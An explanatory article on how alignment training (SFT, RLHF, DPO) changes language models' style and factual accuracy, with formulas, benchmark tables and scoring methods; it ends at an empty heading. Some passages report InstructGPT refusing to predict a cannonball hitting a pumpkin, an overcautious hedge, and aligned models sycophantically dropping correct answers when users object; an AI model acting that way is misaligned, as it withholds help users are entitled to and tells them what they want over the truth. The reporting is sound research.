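# How Alignment Training Changes Style and Factual Accuracy in Language Models

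## Alignment training, style and factual accuracy: the basic ideas

Alignment training turns a language model into an assistant after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Much of alignment training depends on people or other models judging which of two answers is better. These judgments take into account both how an answer reads and whether it is true. In many experiments, ratings rise a lot while the share of true answers hardly changes.

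Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One answer reads "In November 1869." Another reads "The Suez Canal, which joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea and spares ships the voyage around Africa, opened in 1859 under the direction of the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps." The second answer is fuller and better written, but its date is ten years too early, because 1859 is when digging began. A rater who looks up the date will pick the first answer, but one who doesn't know it and is hurrying through a long queue of such pairs may well pick the second.

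*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, collected about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable and blamed the plateau on the raters, who were crowdworkers with simple instructions and an implicit incentive to finish quickly.

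### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so may not carry out a request. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced more requests of the same sort, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. A base model also learns errors from its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

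The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, its first widely deployed line of assistants, from GPT-3.

Preference training comes next, partly because people often find it easier to compare answers than to write them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers can use these pairs in two ways. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to give answers scores that predict the raters' choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward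 model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually PPO) adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, still describes this method as one that all the leading laboratories use. The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO needs less computation but learns only from answers collected beforehand, whereas PPO learns from what the assistant currently writes.

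Many developers now add reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The program compares the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result, or runs code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The reward depends directly on correctness, but this works only for questions with a reference answer or a test. The program usually checks only the final result, not the sentences around it.

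### What the formulas reward

The standard model of a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser). The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, and the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

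Reinforcement learning then looks for the assistant with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and over the assistant's own answers. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the assistant's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Developers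 include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without it the assistant can end up giving only a few high-scoring replies. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and found that human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2.

DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that its best solution has an exact form,

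$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal assistant $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Putting the assistant in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss to minimize that needs no reward model. Write $g_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above its starting value. The loss is then

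$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,g_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is now over the recorded pairs. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14, and the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss has no separate penalty term because the comparison with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ serves the same purpose.

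None of these formulas contains a term for truth. A training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which one the rater preferred. If the hurried rater chose the polished answer about the canal, which wrongly gives 1859, that answer is $y_w$, and training raises its probability relative to the correct one. The penalty offers little protection because it measures distance from the starting model, not from the facts. If the starting model already favoured 1859, the penalty helps preserve the error.

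Human ratings can still favour true answers if raters know or check the facts and are instructed to value accuracy, although reward models also add biases of their own. OpenAI's contractors had truthfulness among their criteria, but they put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

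Discussions of whether alignment training makes models "better" tend to run together several properties that need separate measurements.

- *Style* is the way an answer presents its content, including length, layout, tone and expressed confidence.
- *Helpfulness* is how well an answer does what the user wanted. Researchers mostly measure it by asking raters which answer they prefer, so style and content both feed into the result.
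- *Factual accuracy* is the share of a model's answers, or of its separate claims, that are true. The choice of unit matters. The polished answer about the canal makes roughly four claims, of which three are true, yet as an answer to the question it is wrong. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat "I don't know".
- *Truthfulness* usually means, in this literature, a score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods (one asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack). A model can score as truthful by replying "I have no comment", which is why researchers often report a second figure for answers that are both true and informative. Ivison and colleagues list TruthfulQA under "truthfulness" and a multiple-choice knowledge exam, MMLU, under "factuality". Honesty is a further matter: Ouyang and colleagues did not try to measure it, since that would mean comparing a model's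 statements with its beliefs.
- *Stored knowledge* consists of the facts that a model can recall under some prompt, whether or not it states them in a given answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, suggests a rough test for a model that has begun to fail at something after fine-tuning. If careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back, training suppressed it; if even many examples do not, the model has forgotten it.

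There is reason to expect alignment training to change a model's stored knowledge less than its other characteristics. In 2022, OpenAI described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. This argument is weaker for developers who now devote many more resources to the later stages of training.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

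InstructGPT was an early large test of the whole sequence. Raters preferred the answers of its largest version (175 billion parameters) to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with well-chosen examples. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models invented content on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. In the charts in OpenAI's post, the rate was 17% for InstructGPT and 8% after SFT alone, the stage between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Models thus invented content about twice as often after preference training as they did after only imitating demonstrations, yet raters preferred full-sized InstructGPT to its SFT counterpart in 73%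 of comparisons. Length may explain part of the difference in invented content, since a short answer has less room for it. When discussing the SFT model's low toxicity, the researchers suspected that its replies were very short.

The preference stage did much better on TruthfulQA. The table gives results from Ouyang and colleagues for the largest models. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests, and the last column scores translation from French. Higher scores are better in every column.

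| Model | TruthfulQA, true | TruthfulQA, true and informative | SQuADv2 | DROP | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 64.3 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| SFT only | 52% | 27% | 57.7 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76% | 75% | 43.7 | 13.1 | 24.2 |
| InstructGPT (the same, with pretraining text mixed in) | 71% | 69% | 59.9 | 15.2 | 34.3 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from uninformative ones. Reinforcement learning produced answers that were both true and informative. It is doubtful how far this reflects better knowledge, since Askell and colleagues found that placing TruthfulQA examples in the prompt significantly raised their own models' scores without any training. InstructGPT could also be too cautious. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict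 this accurately. The InstructGPT researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging from raters, whom they had told to reward humility.

The right-hand columns show the losses that came to be called the alignment tax. Before InstructGPT, Christiano (2020) used the phrase more broadly in *Current work in AI alignment*, for anything people give up by insisting on AI systems that share human values. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to lower scores on standard tests, and most later work on language models uses it their way. They recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Strengthening the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model worked less well. In trials on the smallest model, even a hundred times the usual $\beta$ did not restore the scores.

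Some of the tax may come from style. The scores in the last three columns come from prompts without examples. When the prompt included a few solved examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and came within two points of it on DROP. Both tests measure the overlap between the model's words and a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply can lose marks. Examples show the model what form to use.

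The size of the tax also depends heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the effects of applying a variant of DPO to a 4-billion-parameter model. Performance on extracting information stayed within five points of its earlier level, JSON output got slightly worse, and performance on a routing task got severely worse. None of these tasks tests general knowledge, and neither do the reading tests in the InstructGPT study, which supply the passage the model needs.

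## Fourteen preference datasets tested on one model

The InstructGPT results came from one company's raters, who followed one set of instructions. Training on other preferences might have produced a different balance between style and accuracy. Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested this on Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. They ran DPO on it 14 separate times, each time with different preference pairs, and scored every resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks.

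The pairs came from the web, from people and from language models. In the web data, the preferred answer is the Reddit or Stack Exchange reply with more votes. In the human data, either paid raters or visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compared or rated models' answers. In the synthetic data, a model such as GPT-4 supplied the judgments, the answers or both. UltraFeedback, a synthetic set with answers from 17 models, counts as two of the 14 datasets. One version chooses the preferred answer by GPT-4's overall score, and the other by the average of GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness.

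### What the scores stand for

The researchers grouped their benchmarks under six abilities, and some of the labels are broader than the tests they cover. "Factuality" is measured only by MMLU, where the model picks the letter of one of four options and never has to state a fact in its own words. "Truthfulness" is measured only by TruthfulQA, in the version where the model writes its answer, and an answer counts only if two specially trained classifiers judge it both true and informative.

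The "instruction following" score is the average of three tests. In AlpacaEval 1 and 2, an AI judge compares the model's answer with another model's. In IFEval, a program checks whether the answer obeys explicit constraints, such as a minimum of 400 words. This average therefore depends a good deal on presentation. The other three abilities are reasoning (school mathematics and a set of hard puzzles), coding and safety, each measured by two benchmarks.

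| Training | Source of preferences | Pairs | Factuality | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (base model) | – | – | 52.0 | 32.7 | – |
| Tülu 2 13B (SFT only) | – | – | 55.4 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
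| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 44.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Synthetic | 19,465 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 46.3 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 46.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
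| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspects | Synthetic | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

Thirteen of the 14 runs changed factuality by no more than 0.3 points, and the other, on HH-RLHF, lowered it by 0.7. Chance alone can produce shifts of a few tenths. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a later model family from the same institute, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran their benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. Their set-up differed from the one used for Tülu 2, so these figures are only a rough guide.

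Truthfulness and instruction following changed far more. The best dataset, UltraFeedback with averaged aspects, raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6.

SFT had already raised the MMLU score from 52.0 to 55.4, a larger gain than any preference dataset produced. It is unclear how much of this gain came from new knowledge. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists FLAN v2, a large compilation of standard language-processing tasks, among the sources of Tülu 2's prompts. The MMLU prompt contained no solved examples, so practice on such tasks may simply have made the model better at taking the exam.

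### Better labels, another algorithm and a larger reward model

Rating answers on separate aspects improved results. The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same answers and have the same number of pairs, but averaging the aspect scores gave results 1.7 points higher on both truthfulness and instruction following than using the overall score. HelpSteer, whose human raters also scored aspects separately, has 9,270 pairs. Its average across all six abilities was 58.0, compared with 58.1 for HH-RLHF, which is 17 times as large. Ivison and colleagues left the verbosity rating out of the average when they built the HelpSteer pairs. These differences in rating did not affect MMLU scores.

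The researchers then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The truthfulness results varied by dataset. PPO scored higher than DPO with UltraFeedback (71.5 against 69.3) but much lower with Nectar (60.1 against 68.1). Average factuality differed by 0.1 points.

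Training with a larger reward model did not improve factuality, although a larger model might be expected to recognize more false statements. The researchers replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, both trained on UltraFeedback. When each model picked the best of 16 answers from Tülu 2, the larger one raised average performance by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. Much of this advantage disappeared when the reward models were used in PPO training. Switching to the larger one raised the assistant's score on the school mathematics benchmark from 53 to 58, but its average over all abilities rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and factuality fell from 56.0 to 55.4.

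### Does preference training teach facts?

Ivison and colleagues concluded that preference training on existing public data mostly improves chat abilities and style, and is weaker at teaching new facts. Several of their side experiments support this.

One experiment split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Pairs whose preferred answers came from the strongest group, which included GPT-4, should contain more correct information than pairs from the weakest group, which included the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Training on 10,000 pairs from each group gave almost the same factuality score, 55.3 for the strong group and 55.2 for the weak one. Truthfulness was slightly higher with the weak group (60.5 against 58.9). Which answer GPT-4 preferred seems to have mattered more than the quality of the answers.

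In another experiment, the researchers trained their best PPO model for three passes through the data instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising and its MMLU score barely changed, but its mathematics score peaked after the first pass and its IFEval score peaked halfway through that pass. A developer tracking only AlpacaEval would have kept training while those two scores fell. The researchers also found that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest with the weakest penalty for moving away from the starting model. They attributed this to the reward model having learned from the preferences of GPT-4, which also judges the AlpacaEval comparisons.

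The gains in truthfulness seem to reflect a change in how the model answers more than new knowledge. TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model resists tempting falsehoods, while MMLU, the factuality measure, tests whether it knows the answer. Training on 811 pairs built from TruthfulQA's own questions, which the researchers had removed from the main UltraFeedback runs, did not improve the TruthfulQA score, which ended at 55.7. Training on 2,339 pairs from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, raised it to 60.8. Stack Exchange votes mostly concern specialist questions rather than popular misconceptions, yet training on all 500,000 pairs raised the score to 67.4. With 60,908 pairs, it stayed at 56.2. Meta's own assistant, Llama 2 Chat, which has the same base model as Tülu 2, is a more extreme case. It scored 88.0 on truthfulness but 53.2 on factuality, only 1.2 points above the base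 model.

However, the evidence does not fully support the word "style", because none of the 11 benchmarks measures tone or layout separately from content, and a rise in instruction following can include real gains in usefulness. Most of the datasets also gave DPO little chance to teach facts, because their labels recorded which answer somebody liked or voted for. In PRM800k, by contrast, each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem. Training on it raised the reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7 but produced the lowest truthfulness and instruction-following scores of all 14 runs. Pairs that contrast true and false factual claims might similarly improve factual accuracy, but no dataset in the study was designed around that contrast.

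A stable MMLU score also doesn't show whether the model still gives users accurate answers. A model could keep all its stored knowledge and still write longer answers with more false details, and a test that collects only letters would miss this. It would also miss how the model responds when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When the user merely doubted a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it. Every version that had gone through alignment training gave it up more often than its base model did.

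The main experiments cover one model from 2023, in English. A repeat with the newer Llama 3 8B gave similar results, though factuality changed slightly more. DPO on UltraFeedback raised factuality from 58.0 to 59.4, truthfulness from 59.2 to 71.4, and instruction following from 42.6 to 50.4. Other studies got different results; the SOS-Bench study, covered in a later section, found that world knowledge fell after DPO.

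### Later models, scored after every stage

Three later open projects published scores for each stage of training, so the pattern can be checked on newer models and with more preference data. Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2, starts from Llama 3.1 and uses up to about 350,000 preference pairs. The Olmo 3 team trained its own base models. Apertus comes from a group of Swiss public institutions, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its October 2026 version.

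All three projects add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 apply it after DPO, and Apertus applies it before. The table gives results for large versions of each. For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the recall column shows PopQA, which asks for short facts about people, places and works without giving answer options. For Apertus, it shows SwitzerlandQA, a test of knowledge about Switzerland. Test settings vary between projects, so only changes within a model are meaningful.

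| Model | Stage | MMLU | Recall | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 78.9 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| | then DPO | 83.3 | 46.3 | 67.9 | 49.6 |
| | then reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 49.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | SFT | 79.0 | 23.7 | – | 42.2 |
| | then DPO | 81.9 | 28.5 | – | 69.7 |
| | then reinforcement learning | 80.9 | 25.0 | – | 59.8 |
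| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT | 75.1 | 68.5 | – | 22.6 |
| | then reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 67.6 | – | 25.9 |
| | then DPO | 77.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 59.4 |

DPO raised the win rate by between 23 and 34 points, while no factual score in the table moved by much more than five points. Tülu 3 fits the older pattern best. At DPO, its PopQA score fell by 2.3 points in the 70-billion-parameter model, stayed at 29.3 in the 8-billion model and slipped from 55.7 to 55.4 in the 405-billion model. TruthfulQA rose by 12 points at 70 billion and by 9 at 8 billion. Lambert and colleagues used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, in which layout and fluency cannot raise the score. DPO must therefore have changed which claims the model favours, not only how it words them.

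MMLU, which had stayed flat before, rose at DPO in all three models in the table. One likely reason is that Lambert and colleagues let the model reason in writing before choosing an option, which makes the exam a test of reasoning as well as memory. The Olmo 3 results support this explanation. The family's Think models learn during SFT to write out long reasoning before they answer, and DPO barely changed their MMLU scores (74.9 before and 74.8 after at 7 billion parameters, 85.3 and 85.2 at 32 billion), but it added two to three points to the Instruct models. The Apertus results fit less well, since DPO also raised MMLU with the models' optional thinking mode on, by 3.5 points for the small model and 2.0 for the large one. That mode is fairly weak at mathematics, so DPO may have improved the reasoning itself.

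PopQA scores in Olmo 3 are the clearest exception to the pattern. They rose by four to five points during DPO in all four models for which Ettinger and colleagues give stage scores, and the standard deviation between runs on this test averaged only 0.16. The preference pairs may explain the rise. In many of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which score 88.8 and 55.8 on MMLU. The smaller model's answers probably contain many more factual errors, so these pairs would often have paired a true claim with a false one, much as PRM800k does for mathematics.

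Even so, the scores could have risen without the models learning new facts. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which scored 20.8 on PopQA. Its own SFT stage lowered the score to 16.5, and DPO raised it back to 20.7. DPO seems to have restored access to facts the model had already stored, although the Think model also had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

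Reinforcement learning then undid much of the gain. The PopQA score fell to 14.1 in this model, below its score after SFT, and from 28.5 to 25.0 in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. The training tasks at this stage were general chat, mathematics and code, so they did little to reward recall of obscure facts. A search tool affected accuracy far more than any training stage. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the finished 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 3.3% from memory and 79.2% with search.

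In Apertus, some of the changes in win rates came with an obvious change in style. Reinforcement learning had shortened the larger model's chat answers to an average of 253 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and DPO on pairs collected beforehand lengthened them to 495. The Olmo 3 researchers found that the preferred answers in their data tended to be longer than the rejected ones, so they kept only chat pairs in which the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens.

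One further stage trained the smaller Apertus model to follow a published charter of values. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.7 to 42.7, while its MMLU score went from 70.7 to 70.6 and its SwitzerlandQA score stayed at 64.6.

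## How factual benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The best preference dataset raised Tülu 2's TruthfulQA score by 12.7 points and left its MMLU score almost unchanged, partly because the two tests score answers differently. A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, and benchmarks differ in how they score each outcome. Alignment training can make a model more likely to guess, more likely to abstain or more talkative. Any of these can change its factual score even if it has learned no new facts.

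### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 48 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 32.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 48% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 50% | 71% |
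| F1 | harmonic mean of the two figures above | 50% | 57% |
| Right minus wrong | per 100 questions | 0 | 28 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 38% |

Model A scores better than Model B on accuracy but worse on every other measure. If both models know the same facts and A guesses wherever B abstains, 2 of A's 32 guesses were right and 30 were wrong. The guesses raised A's accuracy because that measure gives a wrong answer the same zero as an abstention. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put B ahead.

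The other measures have weaknesses too. A model could score 100% on attempted questions by answering one question correctly and declining the other 99. F1 prevents this but still encourages some guessing, because an extra answer raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Model B would therefore gain by guessing whenever it was at least 29% sure. The hallucination rate ignores right answers, so a model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong answers and no abstentions has a rate of 100%. Right minus wrong requires deciding how bad a falsehood is, and deducting one point per error may be far too lenient for medical advice.

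### Multiple choice and common falsehoods

MMLU has about 14,000 four-option test questions from 57 subjects and counts a blank the same as a wrong answer. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest scores $k+(1-k)/4$ on average. On that assumption, Tülu 2's score of 55.4% after SFT corresponds to knowing about 41% of the answers, although real models can often rule out an option or two. Alignment training can raise the score by teaching the model to give its answer letter in the expected format, or to reason before choosing.

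Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common myths. A base model's training data usually contains both the myth and its correction, so alignment training can raise the score just by making the correction more likely than the myth. When a model misses an MMLU question on contract law, there is often no popular myth involved, and the model lacks the fact or cannot reason its way to it.

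*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes copied misconceptions, which later training reduces, from arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

TruthfulQA has several weaknesses as a measure of truth:

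- Its questions say little about how often a model gets a date or a dosage wrong.
- Lin and colleagues selected more than half of the questions because GPT-3 tended to fail them. This lowers GPT-3's own score and flatters any model compared with it, including InstructGPT.
- The options in the multiple-choice form give away too much. In 2025, Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's creators have since recommended a version with two options per question.
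- Richard Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that, across many models, scores on the multiple-choice form closely follow general capability. A high score therefore doesn't isolate honesty.

Tülu 3's 12-point gain came from the multiple-choice form, so that form's weakness affects this evidence too. DPO may have taught the model to favour the wording typical of correct options as well as the correct claims.

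### Short questions answered from memory

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions with one short, undisputed answer each. A grading model labels every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and all the measures in the table above can be calculated from these labels. Google researchers later removed duplicates and faulty reference answers to produce SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports accuracy on this version of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

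PopQA consists of about 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata. The original scoring rule counts a reply as correct if it contains any of the accepted answers. A reply that names three possible birthplaces thus has three chances to be right, while "I don't know" scores zero. Small changes in score are therefore hard to interpret. The slight drop in Tülu 3 70B's score during DPO, for example, could mean that the model recalled less, abstained more or listed fewer candidates.

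### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes right and wrong claims. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a biography into single claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. A model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to safe claims, or by declining to write about obscure people, since the basic score leaves refusals out.

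Google DeepMind's LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, comes with a measure called F1@K that also rewards quantity. If an answer contains $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is the share of claims that are true, and $R_K$ compares the number of true claims with $K$, the number a user is assumed to want. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

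The short answer about the Suez Canal makes one claim, which is true, and the polished answer makes four, of which three are true. FActScore would give them 100% and 75%. With $K$ set to 4, F1@K gives the short answer 0.40 and the polished one 0.75, although only the short one answers the question correctly. Training can therefore raise F1@K by making models add claims, as some of the methods in a later section do.

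VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Answers may also contain advice, opinions or hypothetical examples that no source could confirm, and a checker that treats these as claims will count many as unsupported. VeriScore also uses F1@K, with $K$ based on the median number of claims in models' answers, so an answer with too few supported claims scores lower.

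In a faithfulness test, the model must answer using only a supplied text, and the grader checks whether that text supports each claim. A faithful summary of a mistaken article therefore gets full marks even though it repeats the mistakes. Alignment training can improve faithfulness substantially without adding knowledge, because the model only needs to stay within the supplied text.

### The four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard

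*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods. Google researchers designed the suite, and the data science platform Kaggle runs it and keeps part of each question set private. The FACTS Score is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy on the suite's four parts.

| Part | Task | Questions | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Recall a short fact without tools | 2,104 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
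| Search | Find an answer with a search tool | 1,884 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 1,522 | An automated judge with a list of facts |
| Grounding | Write a long answer from a document | 860 in the public set | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |

The Parametric questions cover topics that users care about, and their answers are in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues discarded every question that any of five open-weight models answered correctly from memory, so a score of 55% on the rest doesn't mean that a model is wrong 45% of the time in ordinary use. The judge, Gemini, grades each answer three times and labels it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. A panel of models from three companies produced the same rankings as Gemini alone.

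Most Search questions take several steps to answer. For example, one asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years, and the model must first work out who the boxers were. All models use the same search engine, so the scores reflect how well each model searches rather than the quality of its tools.

In the Multimodal part, human annotators list the essential facts that a good answer needs, along with other relevant facts about the image. The judge passes an answer only if it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model correctly described all four essential facts about a mural, but failed because it added that the artist's signature was white, when the signature is listed as black. Extra detail can therefore make an answer fail here, whereas under F1@K it usually raises the score.

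The Grounding part uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens and keeps the prompts of the original test, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. An answer fails if it contains even one claim that the document doesn't support. Because a model could avoid errors by saying almost nothing, the judges also reject answers that don't meet the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the reply that the company "faced challenges" fails even though the document supports it.

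These judges often disagree with human raters. The raters had checked 320 answers and found 79% of them faithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%, while a judge that passed every answer would have agreed on 79%. Cheng and colleagues chose these two judges because they scored best on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful answers. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful answers, and that GPT-5 caught 46 but also wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 faithful ones. Small differences between models' Grounding scores may therefore come from the judges' errors.

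### What the average conceals

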